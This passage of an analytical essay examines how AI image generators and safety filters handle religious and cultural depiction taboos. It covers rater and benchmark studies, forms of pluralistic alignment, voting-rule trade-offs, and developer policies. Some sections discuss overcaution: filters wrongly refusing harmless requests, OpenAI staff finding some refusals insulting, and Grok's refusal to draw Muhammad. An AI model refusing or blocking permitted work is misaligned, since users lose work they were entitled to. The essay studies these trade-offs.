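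A setting chosen in advance could prevent this. A Muslim user could tell the generator never to show prophets' faces, a Sikh could rule out animated Gurus, and a bereaved family could exclude one relative's likeness for a few months. This would be a simple case of steerable pluralism, in which a system can be set to answer from a chosen perspective. It would avoid much of the work that the German editors dreaded, because volunteers would not have to label millions of old pictures. The system would apply the user's description to each new picture, though it would still have to recognise the subject.

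The setting would protect only the user who chose it, not a mourner or believer who later sees a picture someone else made on another website. A generator could attach a plain description of the subject to each file, such as "depicts Muhammad, face visible", and websites could let readers hide pictures based on it. The description would be most reliable when the user had named the subject, and anyone could remove it before posting. The German editors' fear would apply here too, since a government could use the same description to block the picture for everyone.

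## Whether models and safety filters recognise local norms

A user who tells an image generator never to show a prophet's face relies on the system to recognise a prophet, as does a developer who builds the same norm into the model, the request check or the image check. Safety filters typically apply one standard of harm everywhere. This makes them culture-blind judges, meaning raters or filters that score an image or request without any particular community's knowledge. Several research teams have measured what such judges miss.

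### How much raters' backgrounds matter

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people from 30 groups, defined by combinations of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. The raters judged 1,000 generated images, each shown with its prompt. Each image had raters from at least 20 of the groups, and the main analysis used 31,980 responses. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, named the dataset DIVE.

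DIVE's images came from an earlier public contest to provoke generators into harmful output. Rastogi and colleagues favoured images on which the contest's raters had disagreed, so DIVE probably contains more disagreement than a set of images from ordinary requests would.

Each rater scored how harmful they found an image and how harmful they thought others would find it. The table gives the chance that the first person in each pair gave the higher score, where 50% would mean no difference.

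| Comparison | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| A woman and a man | 55% | 52% |
| A Black rater and a White rater | 57% | 53% |
| A Gen Z rater and a Gen X rater | 50.3% | 50.2% |

These differences are modest, and they shrink when people estimate someone else's reaction. This is mildly encouraging for safety teams because it suggests that outsiders can partly anticipate offence they don't feel themselves.

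Small differences between individuals can still change a panel's verdict. Safety evaluations often use only three to five raters per image, so the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five from their data. Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else would probably have passed.

The contest's policy-trained raters and two automated filters, LlavaGuard and Google's ShieldGemma, all passed 307 of those 450 images. Judged against the 637 raters' most common scores, all three missed bias more often than sexually explicit imagery.

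DIVE is much weaker evidence about depiction taboos, partly because every rater lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. The researchers did not recruit by religion, and only 17 prompts contained religious terms. They also counted Middle Eastern people as East Asian. Ethnicity would be a poor substitute for religion, because East Asian and Latinx raters agreed with their own group about as much as with everyone else.

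### What local participants objected to

Charvi Rastogi also led *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), a study that looked for harms outside the usual categories. The participants were students at four universities, in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. They typed a prompt, looked at 12 images from several generators and submitted any they considered harmful. The dataset, PLACES, has 26,139 prompt-image pairs: 7,536 from Karnataka, 6,886 from Punjab, 6,565 from Ghana and 5,152 from Nigeria.

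The submission form listed standard harms such as violence, sexual imagery and stereotypes, but participants could also choose "Other" and explain the problem in their own words. Participants wrote such comments for 15.3% of the pairs. Nigerian participants commented on only 0.3% of theirs, so the researchers left Nigeria out of their analysis of the comments.

That analysis turned up many cases of what Rastogi and colleagues call "normative dissonance", a mismatch between the harm categories common in safety guidelines and the moral boundaries of the participants' communities. Participants objected to a Hindu man eating beef in front of Ganesh, the elephant-headed god, to a Quran with pork, and to a Sikh man smoking beside the holy water at the Golden Temple. Some complaints concerned details of ritual, such as visitors wearing sandals in a temple or a man offering Ganesh tulsi (holy basil)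 leaves. One participant flagged a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque in Hyderabad.

ShieldGemma 2, an image filter, rated 55.5% of all submitted pictures safe. The researchers ran it with its standard categories of violence, sexually explicit imagery and dangerous content. A picture of a Quran with pork can fall outside all three.

Most of these complaints are about what people in the picture are doing, which is different from a norm against making the picture. Ghanaian participants flagged an image of Ga fishermen fishing on a Tuesday, which their custom forbids. The taboo is on fishing, and an artist might teach children the rule by drawing a man who breaks it. Similarly, a newspaper could illustrate a report about someone smoking at the Golden Temple without endorsing the smoking, though many Sikhs would dislike the picture.

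Other complaints were about accuracy. A request for Varaha, the boar-headed form of the god Vishnu, produced Ganesh, and the goddess Saraswati appeared with a guitar instead of her traditional *veena*. Better training data could fix both errors. None of the religious examples the researchers describe clearly involves a figure whom nobody may depict.

The method also can't show how common an objection is. Participants were trying to produce harmful pictures, and a submission needed only one person's judgement and a supervisor's approval. All were university students, and the sessions were in English. Some Muslims in Hyderabad might well see the carol singers as a sign of good relations between neighbours. The study used older generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Imagen 2, so current models may get more of the gods right. But a more capable model would draw the pork and the Quran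 just as readily, unless its developer had taught it the norm.

### Disagreement within a country

Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, originally planned a standard benchmark of cultural sensitivity. Specialists in cultural studies at their workshops warned against a universal test, so the researchers asked small groups to discuss pictures of their own countries instead. The project involved 59 people from 19 countries. For the final evaluation, Google's Gemini generated 312 pictures of eight countries, showing subjects such as breakfasts, birthday parties and families. A team member from each country judged its pictures alongside outside evaluators, who numbered 16 across all the countries.

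The Ugandan group called 60% of its pictures demeaning. Gemini drew rural poverty and grass-thatched huts even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital, and one evaluator worried that such pictures would put off tourists. The Swiss group found stereotypes in every picture of Switzerland but called none demeaning, explaining that they matched an idealised image the country promotes, partly to attract tourists. A filter that counted stereotypes would therefore have given the Swiss pictures the worst result.

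The Swiss felt that their country had more control over how others saw it. A similar difference in control may affect depiction taboos, since a community that can publish its own pictures widely has less to fear from pictures made by outsiders.

Members of the same group also disagreed. The only woman in the Nigerian group considered one portrait demeaning, while the two men were satisfied with it. In the South Korean group, the youngest participant objected to a face with "double eyelids" because she thought it reinforced harmful beauty standards, but two 57-year-olds did not find it demeaning. The groups are too small to show whether gender or age caused these disagreements, but a single score for "Nigeria" or "South Korea" would hide them.

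One workshop participant suggested that models should refuse to generate anything about small communities that have chosen to keep their information out of training data. This suggestion comes closer to a depiction taboo than anything in the evaluation, but Kiden and colleagues did not test it. They also acknowledge that writing every prompt in English and treating each country as a culture limited their work.

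### What a culture-blind judge misses

In China, a man's green cap suggests that his wife is unfaithful, but most viewers would see nothing wrong with a picture of a man in a bright green cap beside his wife and her colleague. Jang, Son and colleagues (2026) tested whether automated judges recognise such meanings in *CuRSE-Bench*. They used 10,709 culture-specific prompts across six regions and ten types of harm, each based on a meaning that at least two sources document. They also used 2,648 controls, whose harm is obvious without local knowledge, such as a hooded figure pointing a gun at a shop clerk.

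Two judges, both the language model Qwen3.5-27B, scored each prompt from 0 to 10. They had the same scoring task but different instructions. One judge's instructions told it to act as a cultural anthropologist of the relevant region and summarised what such a person would know. The other's gave it no particular cultural background.

| | Regional judge | Culture-blind judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
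| Culture-specific prompts | 7.74 | 6.92 | +0.82 |
| Controls | 6.63 | 6.65 | −0.02 |

The regional judge scored the culture-specific prompts higher but not the controls, so something in the anthropologist role's instructions affected those prompts in particular rather than making the model harsher overall.

The culture-blind judge still gave the culture-specific prompts a fairly high score, slightly above the controls. One reason is that the task named the type of harm. Asking for a rating of how strongly a picture shows "mockery" hints that the green cap may mean something. Jang and colleagues therefore expect a filter without that hint to miss more.

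They then checked whether the gap came from regional knowledge or from the instruction to act as an expert. They gave the East Asian judge three versions of its instructions that differed only in the knowledge they contained. Its average score for the East Asian prompts was 7.67 with East Asian knowledge, 7.45 with no regional knowledge and 7.16 with European knowledge. European knowledge was worse than none, apparently because it directed the model's attention to symbols that were not in the picture.

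The researchers' numbers support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the gap is an effect of cultural knowledge. Correct knowledge added only 0.22 points in this test, whereas the gap for East Asia in the main experiment was 0.95. Only the regional judges had instructions to consider subtle and coded meanings, which probably explains a good part of the difference between them and the culture-blind judge. In a pilot with 120 prompts, the gap disappeared when every judge received that hint and the regional judges also had instructions not to inflate their scores. A developer might therefore improve a filter by instructing it to look for hidden meanings, before adding any regional knowledge.

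Giving a judge knowledge of one region can also make it slightly worse at recognising another region's norms. Judges with Asian or Middle Eastern knowledge scored the European and North American prompts 0.19 points lower than the culture-blind judge did. A company serving the whole world would have to choose which knowledge each filter gets, or run several judges and decide what to do when they disagree.

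The gap was largest for North America, at 1.25 points, and smallest for Europe, at 0.55. Jang and colleagues warn against using these figures to measure how easily people in a region take offence. The European prompts included many far-right symbols that the culture-blind judge already recognised.

The benchmark leaves out Central Asia, Oceania and all of Africa except Egypt, which the researchers count as part of the Middle East. All of its prompts are in English. It also has no controls for political and religious harm, because the researchers considered both to depend on a particular country's history or a particular religion. The comparison is therefore weakest for the category closest to most of the taboos in dispute.

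They also removed items whose meaning people in the same region dispute. This makes sense for a test that needs correct answers, but the benchmark therefore can't measure how a judge handles disagreement within a community. Such a rule would exclude, for example, the question of whether a Muslim may paint a reverent portrait of Muhammad.

### Simulated judges and real people

Every score in CuRSE-Bench came from a language model. At least one of 26 volunteer native speakers confirmed that each culture-specific prompt was harmful in its region, but the volunteers did not score the prompts. The study therefore can't show how close 7.74 is to the score people in the region would give. Three volunteers, two from Egypt and one from the United Arab Emirates, covered a "Middle East" that also included Iran, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan.

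DIVE allows a more direct comparison, because Rastogi and colleagues had real ratings from each group. They told a small version of Google's Gemma model to rate images as, for example, an Asian woman of Generation X. Its scores had an average correlation of about 0.23 with those of the people it was imitating, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relationship. Without a demographic description, the correlation was 0.02, so the description helped, but the imitation was still poor. Larger and newer models may do much better.

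Some problems would remain even with a far more capable model. One simulated expert on the Middle East gives one score, but Muslim authorities reach opposite conclusions about pictures of Muhammad. A developer could simulate several experts, but would have to decide how many should represent Salafi scholars and how many should represent followers of al-Sistani. A simulated elder also cannot grant a waiver, because only actual people have the authority to do so.

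The sources used to build a simulated judge can also reflect an outsider's view. CuRSE-Bench links some pictures of South American folk saints, such as Santa Muerte, to crime. Jang and colleagues admit that these saints have many law-abiding followers, and that relying on news and legal sources risks treating a minority's worship as criminal. They describe the labels as provisional. A filter trained on these labels would recognise what the police associate with the image, and might block someone from making a prayer card.

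### Recognising a norm and following it

A high score means a picture may offend someone. The system still has to determine who the norm applies to, whether anyone has waived it and how to respond. The PLACES paper leaves open how systems should respond to normative dissonance.

If a filter refused every request that scored 7 or more, it would allow a request with the average CuRSE-Bench scores when using the culture-blind judge but refuse it when using the regional one. With a limit of 6, it would refuse the request under either judge. No benchmark can determine the limit, because it depends on how much offence the company is willing to risk and how many harmless requests it is willing to refuse.

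A filter that recognises more local taboos can also wrongly refuse more requests. A user in Dublin might ask for a couple at a St Patrick's Day party, with the husband in a green hat. In China, a green hat implies that a man's wife is unfaithful, and a filter that applied this meaning without considering the setting would block an ordinary holiday picture. Filters also need to consider the user's purpose. CuRSE-Bench includes a garlanded cow entering a butcher's yard as an example of religious harm in South Asia, but a Hindu campaigner against cow slaughter might want that picture for a poster.

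Better knowledge of local norms can also be a reason to comply with a request. Grok's refusal to draw Muhammad for Laura Loomer did not take account of Shia views, which would give a model more reason to draw a respectful portrait for a Shia user. A model that recognises a norm can also do something other than refuse, such as ask about the user's purpose, explain the norm or use raters' scores to choose between several versions of a picture.

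### Norms that none of these studies tests

Other benchmarks measure whether a generator draws a culture's objects correctly. For *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) collected 300 cultural artifacts from 64 countries and asked people who identified with each culture to rate the generated pictures. One generator, given only the name "banku", a Ghanaian dumpling, drew a bank. More faithful pictures score higher on such a test, but the owners of a restricted ceremonial design fear exactly that kind of faithful reproduction.

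The table sets some of the norms in dispute beside the closest evidence from these studies.

| Norm | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No portraits of Muhammad | The Middle Eastern religious prompts of Jang and colleagues | The cartoon disputes, and disagreement among Muslims |
| No acted or animated Sikh Gurus | Comments from Punjab in the PLACES dataset of Rastogi and colleagues | Video, and the difference between a printed portrait and an animation |
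| No images of the recently dead | None | Aboriginal participants, and permissions that change |
| No close-ups of sacred sites or copies of secret designs | The accuracy ratings of Rege and colleagues | Whether anyone should make the picture |
| Acceptance of Himba dress | Ratings of explicit images in the DIVE dataset of Rastogi and colleagues | Raters who live in Himba communities |
| Limits on publishing a child's picture | None | The wishes of the child and both parents |

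The first gap is surprising because the instructions for CuRSE-Bench's Middle Eastern judge name Jyllands-Posten and Charlie Hebdo. Jang and colleagues checked whether this gave the judge an unfair advantage and found that none of the 10,709 prompts referred to either case.

Mourning restrictions would need a different kind of test, because the right answer changes when the family changes its mind. Researchers could invent a singer, a death notice and two statements from her family, the first asking for no images and the second permitting them. They could then give a generator with web access the same request before the death, during mourning and after the second statement. A model that refused all three requests would recognise the norm but be wrong to refuse the first and third. Using an invented singer would keep the names of real families' dead relatives out of a public benchmark.

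## Three forms of pluralistic alignment applied to a single picture

Even a generator that recognises every relevant norm has to decide what to draw when the norms conflict. Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to serve people whose values conflict, instead of fitting it to one average view. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues distinguish three forms of it in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). They wrote about language models but expect their definitions to apply to other systems.

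- **Overton pluralism** means giving the whole range of reasonable answers in one response. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it.
- **Steerable pluralism** means letting a system be set to answer from a chosen perspective, which the answer must reflect faithfully.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving different answers in proportion to how common they are in a population. If 30% of the population would give an answer, the system gives it 30% of the time.

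Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in each form. Overton pluralism can create false balance, and it needs responses long enough to hold several answers. With steerable pluralism, someone must decide which perspectives to allow, and a label as broad as "Muslim" invites stereotypes. Distributional pluralism repeats common views most often, even when they are harmful. It also needs a reference population, and the right one isn't obvious for a product with users worldwide.

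### What later research adds

Language models still cover only a minority of views. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 1,208 people in the United States rated how well eight models' answers represented their opinions. The researchers grouped participants who agreed with each other's statements, and counted a group's view as covered if the group rated an answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. The models covered 35% to 41% of the views on average. The best answers from all eight models together covered only 69%.

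A model can also mention the right topics but leave out what people think about them. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared generated reviews with human ones. Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the topics when prompted to write as different people, but all the models covered considerably fewer of the perspectives on those topics. Grok's refusal to draw Muhammad had a similar fault, because it mentioned Shia Muslims but misreported what many of them believe.

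In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) survey 70 works and argue that a claim about pluralism must state whose preferences define success. Only 29 of the works specified both a form of pluralism and a human population to measure it against. Four of those 29 studied Overton pluralism, all for a population as a whole. The survey therefore found no qualifying test of whether a model covers the range of opinion within a single group, such as Muslims.

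Other researchers criticise the framework itself. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that it covers too little of how people organise and contest their values. This matters for mourning restrictions, because a count of opinions would give the opinion of a dead singer's daughter no more weight than a fan's. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) would allow Overton and steerable pluralism only above an "objective floor". The universal limit on sexual images of children is such a floor.

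### Why showing every option is not neutral

A written answer can report that many Sunni authorities object to pictures of Muhammad and that al-Sistani permits respectful ones, without breaking either rule. If an image generator draws one picture with a face and another without to include both positions, it has already made the picture that some Muslims forbid.

*Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a related difference. A language model can explain several ways to be successful in one response, but an image model has to choose one scene. A grid of four pictures allows more scenes, but doesn't solve the problem if someone objects to one of them.

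Leaving the figure out isn't neutral either, because a Shia user who wanted a devotional portrait gets the result a Salafi scholar would prefer. Covering more views also doesn't necessarily make a system seem neutral, even in text. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared models on 15 political questions and found that people in an earlier study had tended to judge the models that represented more viewpoints as more slanted. The correlation was moderate (−0.41) and rested on only seven models.

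A generator can still offer Overton pluralism in words, by describing the options and drawing only the one the user picks. This avoids making forbidden pictures that nobody asked for. The app has to present the choice clearly. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns that a poor interface can reduce a model's diverse output to a single voice. Words can also break a taboo, since some families restrict the use of a dead relative's name as well as her image.

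### One request, four options

Suppose 100 users, divided into groups, ask for a picture of Muhammad receiving the revelation. The generator can show his face, cover it with a veil, as many Ottoman and Persian painters did, write the first revealed verses in calligraphy, or refuse. Each group rates its objection to each option from 0 (none) to 10 (strongest possible). The numbers are invented, and the groups do not represent Sunni Muslims, Shia Muslims or any other real population.

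| Group | Users | Visible face | Veiled face | Calligraphy | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to see the face | 55 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Accepts a figure only with a veil | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Objects to any figure | 20 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| **Worst objection** | | **10** | **8** | **5** | **7** |

**Majority choice** gives everyone the visible face because 55 of the 100 users like it best. The 20 users who object to any figure get the option they consider worst.

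**Sampling in proportion** gives about 55 users a visible face, 25 a veiled face and 20 calligraphy. But the generator picks at random, so about 16 of the 20 users who object to any figure receive one. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) criticises the three forms for assuming that users encounter the whole set of responses. Here each user sees only one picture, so the balance of the full set does little to help those who object to the one they get.

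**Minimising the worst objection** gives everyone calligraphy, because nobody's objection to it exceeds 5. This protects the strictest group, but the other 80 users don't get their first choice.

**A user setting** again produces totals of 55, 25 and 20, but this time each person gets their first choice. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate this difference with two equal groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that reverses the two percentages matches the overall average of 50% but misrepresents both groups.

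Now suppose the users post their pictures, and 300 other people see them. Of these, 25 want to see the face, 75 accept only a veiled figure and 200 object to any figure. Among all 400 people, the three groups make up 20%, 25% and 55%.

| Rule | Result for the 100 requests, counting users only | Result counting all 400 people |
|---|---|---|
| Majority choice | 100 visible faces | 100 calligraphies |
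| Sampling in proportion | 55 visible, 25 veiled, 20 calligraphies | 20 visible, 25 veiled, 55 calligraphies |
| Minimising the worst objection | 100 calligraphies | 100 calligraphies |
| User setting | 55 visible, 25 veiled, 20 calligraphies | No change |

The user setting produces the same pictures because only users can choose a setting. However, it no longer pleases everyone, since 80 of the pictures show a figure and 200 of the viewers object to all 80.

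Minimising the worst objection ignores how many people object, but the result depends heavily on who is counted. If the developer counted only users, and nobody from the strictest group used the generator, the result would be the veiled face, with a worst objection of 2. Counting one non-user from that group would change the result back to calligraphy.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues for considering everyone an AI system affects, which supports counting the 300 viewers. If users kept the pictures private, other people would count only if merely knowing that such pictures exist were enough to affect them, which Feinberg denied.

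### Measuring the strength of an objection

The example assumes that an objection score of 7 means the same from every group, and that people report their scores honestly. If the 55 users who want a face exaggerated their objections to calligraphy and refusal to 9 each, minimising the worst objection would select the veiled face, which they prefer to calligraphy. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences under sampling, where the system follows the preferences of one person drawn at random.

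Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe rules that maximise overall welfare while capping the harm to any individual or group. Among the 100 users, the average objection is 2.7 to the veiled face and 3.25 to calligraphy. A developer who chose the lowest average but allowed no objection above 8 would pick the veiled face. Lowering the cap to 7 would rule out the veiled face and leave calligraphy as the best option. The developer can't work out mathematically which cap is fair.

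The way a developer lists the options can also change which one wins. Suppose the developer lists the visible face as three options, in Persian, Ottoman and modern styles, and its 55 supporters split 19, 18 and 18. The veiled face then has the most first choices, with 25, although nobody has changed their mind about the face. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* gives a similar example, in which voters lose their preferred restaurant because the ballot lists its two floors separately.

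Developers commonly train models by asking people which of two responses they prefer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, in an idealised case, this method ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every alternative a voter ranks below it. Under this rule, the 100 users give the veiled face 205 points, the visible face and calligraphy 165 each, and refusal 65. Ordinary preference training could therefore favour the veiled face, although only 25 users like it best and 20 strongly oppose it.

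Pairwise comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues note that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that such data also lose preferences such as "never" or "not by default, but if requested". A Muslim who believes nobody should depict Muhammad can't answer that neither portrait should exist when asked to compare two portraits of him.

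### Signals for steering

The user setting did best for users in the example, but most people will probably never open a settings menu. A generator could instead steer by other signals, though each has problems.

**Location** is easy to estimate and useful for following local law, but it is as poor a guide to a user's community here as it was in YouTube's country blocks. Rules based on location would be wrong for both a Sikh family in Vancouver who want the rule against animated Gurus and a former Muslim in Lahore who wants to draw a cartoon of Muhammad.

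**Language** has similar problems. Many Arabic speakers are Christians who want pictures of Jesus, and many Punjabi speakers are Muslims rather than Sikhs. Developers also shouldn't expect a model to pick up the right norm from the language of a request. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested six image systems on 960 social scenes that left values open, such as whether a teacher lectures or listens, and scored each value from −1 to +1. Switching from English to Chinese changed no average score by more than 0.09. Changing the stated setting from the United States to China had more effect, raising the score for hierarchy by 0.31 in English prompts, but most systems still leaned the same way on every value. Automated judges produced the scores, and the researchers checked them against human judgments on only 20 images.

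Language had a stronger effect in *SoS* (Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher, 2026), which tested seven older models with requests for people of named nationalities. In at least two languages, six of the models tended to follow the language of the prompt more than the nationality it named, often with stereotyped results. The earlier study measured social values and *SoS* measured people's appearance, so neither tested a depiction taboo. But a model that ignores the prompt's language won't adopt a local norm because of it, and a model that responds too strongly to it may apply a stereotype.

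**A stated preference** is the most reliable signal, especially if it describes pictures instead of the user. A generator can follow "Don't show prophets' faces" directly, but "I am Muslim" could fit either al-Sistani's position or a Salafi one. Stating a belief can also narrow what a model offers. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that language models covered fewer views once a user had revealed their own. Settings should also allow exceptions, because someone who normally avoids such pictures may need one for an art history essay, and on a shared family account someone else may have chosen the setting.

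**The deploying business's setting** works well when users know what kind of service they have chosen. An Islamic school's app could exclude human figures from religious scenes, while a museum's app could allow them. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies steerable pluralism to such differences between organisations, and finds that checking only a model's results can fail to reveal which policy it follows. A model that refuses to draw any bearded man in a turban would pass a test that contained only requests for Muhammad, but it would also refuse the school's history teacher a picture of any other man who fits that description. A business setting also can't represent everyone in the organisation, and a pupil who disagrees with it may have no other generator to use.

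**Inferred religion** is the worst signal. A system could guess a user's faith from their name, contacts or earlier questions about prayer times. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 users want a restriction on prophets' faces. A classifier finds 45 of them but also flags 95 of the other 950. Of the 140 users it flags, 68% don't want the restriction.

A correct guess about a user's religion can do more harm than a mistaken one. If a generator substitutes calligraphy while someone is sharing their screen at work, their colleagues may learn their religion. Records of these guesses would be dangerous in a country that punishes apostasy, especially if they marked someone as no longer believing. EU law gives special protection to data that reveal religious beliefs, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection extends to sensitive facts that someone can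 infer indirectly. A generator can avoid these risks by asking what kind of picture the user wants, without asking why.

### Questions, substitutes, warnings and explanations

Asking takes a little of the user's time but can improve the result. Ma and Oulasvirta (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, developed a system that shows users pictures to find out what they want. In a study with 128 participants, people judged the results 19.8% closer to their intentions, with no increase in workload. For a depiction taboo, however, the system must ask in words, because showing a bare face beside a veiled one to learn which the user prefers would already break the norm.

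A generator also needs rules for when to ask the user for clarification. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) includes one prompt telling a model to ask another question if anything that could matter to the user is still unclear, and another telling it to fill in missing visual details with the most likely choice. Neither prompt accounts for people other than the user, and filling in the most likely details can produce very similar pictures. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues generated 50 pictures per prompt with each of four image models, and 62.8% of those illustrating success showed a man in a suit at an office desk. If a generator gives Muhammad a face because its training data usually show prophets with faces, it makes a religious choice by default.

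A non-figurative alternative replaces the person with something else. For the revelation, this could be the first verses in calligraphy or an empty mountain landscape with light above a cave. For a Sikh Guru, it could be *Ik Onkar*, the Sikh symbol of one God. Substitutes can also cause offence. In 1997 Nike recalled shoes after Muslims complained that the flame-shaped logo resembled the Arabic word for God. For a recently dead singer there may be no safe substitute, because some families also restrict the person's music and artwork. The generator should tell the user about the substitution and let them decline it.

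A warning can hide a picture until someone chooses to see it. In the DIVE study, Rastogi and colleagues first showed raters only the prompt and let them view or skip the image. A generator can do better by warning the user before it draws, because the picture is never made if the user cancels.

An explained refusal prevents the picture altogether, which leaves the user without what they asked for. The company should say whose norm it is following, acknowledge disagreement within the community, and make clear that the decision is the company's own. When it refuses a picture of Uluru, it shouldn't describe the restricted details.

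| Measure | If the norm restricts making | If the norm restricts viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Question in words | Satisfies it only if the user chooses a permitted option | Protects the user, but not later viewers |
| Non-figurative alternative | Satisfies it if the community accepts the substitute | Protects later viewers too |
| Warning after drawing | Does not satisfy it | Protects people who want the chance to look away |
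| Explained refusal | Satisfies it | Protects everyone |

A warning therefore suits some mourners and some Muslims, but not Anangu or anyone who objects to the image being made. The SGPC's rule against animated Gurus also prohibits making the image, so only a substitute or a refusal complies with it.

Questions and warnings also need someone to respond to them. When a publisher's software requests 500 illustrations overnight for a children's history of religion, nobody is there to choose between a veil and calligraphy. Unless the publisher has chosen in advance, the developer's default applies.

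## Who sets the default

A publisher who orders 500 illustrations overnight gets whatever default the developer chose. Religious authorities, Indigenous peoples, governments and users all have some claim to a say in that choice, but none can speak for everyone a picture affects.

### Companies

A developer controls the training, filters and settings, so its staff will set some default even if they never discuss it. In March 2025 OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, explained the image policy in an essay, arguing that AI lab employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create.

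Jang had two main reasons. Staff fail to foresee many good uses of a new tool, including some that seem obvious in hindsight. They also notice the harm a picture might do more readily than the value people lose when they can't make it. She thought people shouldn't have to justify small everyday pleasures, such as a joke between friends, against a hypothetical worst case.

She therefore wanted her colleagues to separate their own discomfort from the potential for real-world harm. Caution had sometimes been insulting, as when the model refused to make a person's eyes look more Asian or their body heavier, which implied that these features were offensive. Jang also opposed a complete ban on swastikas, because they appear in educational and cultural contexts. Hindus, Buddhists and Jains have treated the swastika as sacred for centuries, and a ban meant to spare the victims of Nazism would also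 stop a Hindu family from using the model to put one on a wedding invitation.

But somebody at OpenAI still has to decide what counts as real-world harm. The OECD's *YouTuber Dhruv Rathee Pulls AI-Generated Sikh History Video After Religious Outcry* (2025), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, classified coverage of that video as an incident because of harm to communities. A reviewer applying Jang's test might have called the same reaction discomfort. OpenAI's staff have since made at least one such judgement. The company's September 2026 system card lists religious figures among the things its safeguards should protect against.

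According to Jang, OpenAI did not want to judge which public figures were important enough to deserve protection, so it created an opt-out list that lets anyone the model can depict decide for themselves. This works for living people who know about the list, but only when the person depicted is the one who objects. It does not help with depictions of Muhammad, Guru Nanak or the north-east face of Uluru. After the dispute over Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI let estates opt out on behalf of the dead, but its staff then had to decide who counted as a representative.

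OpenAI's general rules, published in its Model Spec, start from a similar preference for the user. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described an earlier version as supporting people's freedom to explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

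These values can conflict. If a user asks for an animated Guru Nanak, faithfulness to the user's intent favours making it, while care for other people might favour suggesting something else. Because faithfulness comes first, the user will probably get the animation unless one of OpenAI's boundaries rules it out. A Sikh could not tell from the five values whether such a boundary exists.

Other developers have started from different principles. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its model Claude drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and also instructed the model to prefer the response least likely to offend a non-Western audience. Anthropic wrote that instruction for text, but it is closer to a rule about taboos than anything in Jang's essay. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026, notes that xAI aims to "maximize" user control.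 Yet xAI's Grok refused to draw Muhammad for Laura Loomer, so a developer's stated philosophy is a poor guide to how its product will handle a particular request.

### Is permissiveness neutral?

Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* quotes the Model Spec as calling a refusal to discuss a topic "a form of agenda". A company that draws Muhammad on request also has an agenda, because it has rejected the view that nobody should draw him, just as a company that refuses has rejected al-Sistani's view that respectful portraits are permissible. Jang's test comes from the idea in Mill's liberalism that only harm justifies a restriction, and many religious people don't accept that idea.

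A permissive default does let more people follow their own norm than a restrictive one. A Muslim who thinks the portrait is wrong can decline to ask for one, whereas a Shia user can't get one from a generator that refuses. This argument works well for norms that bind only the believer, but it does little for a grieving daughter or for Anangu, who object to what other people make and see.

Jang promised to revise OpenAI's policies in response to real-world feedback. Most of that feedback comes from users, who notice refusals immediately. OpenAI is much less likely to hear from bereaved families who don't use the product.

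### The SGPC's letters

Religious bodies have begun to complain directly to AI companies. Moudgil (2025), in *SGPC Raises Objection To AI-Generated Misinformation On Sikhism*, reported that the SGPC, the elected Sikh temple committee, announced on 31 July 2025 that it had emailed ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Grok, Gemini, Meta, Midjourney, Runway and eight other AI platforms. The committee had to work out for itself which companies made which products. Its list included DALL·E 2, an image generator OpenAI had long since replaced, and named both Google and two of Google's products.

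The SGPC asked the platforms to make corrections at once and stop spreading inaccurate information. Its president, Harjinder Singh Dhami, complained of distorted scripture and of "altered images" of the Gurus. None of the companies appears to have replied publicly.

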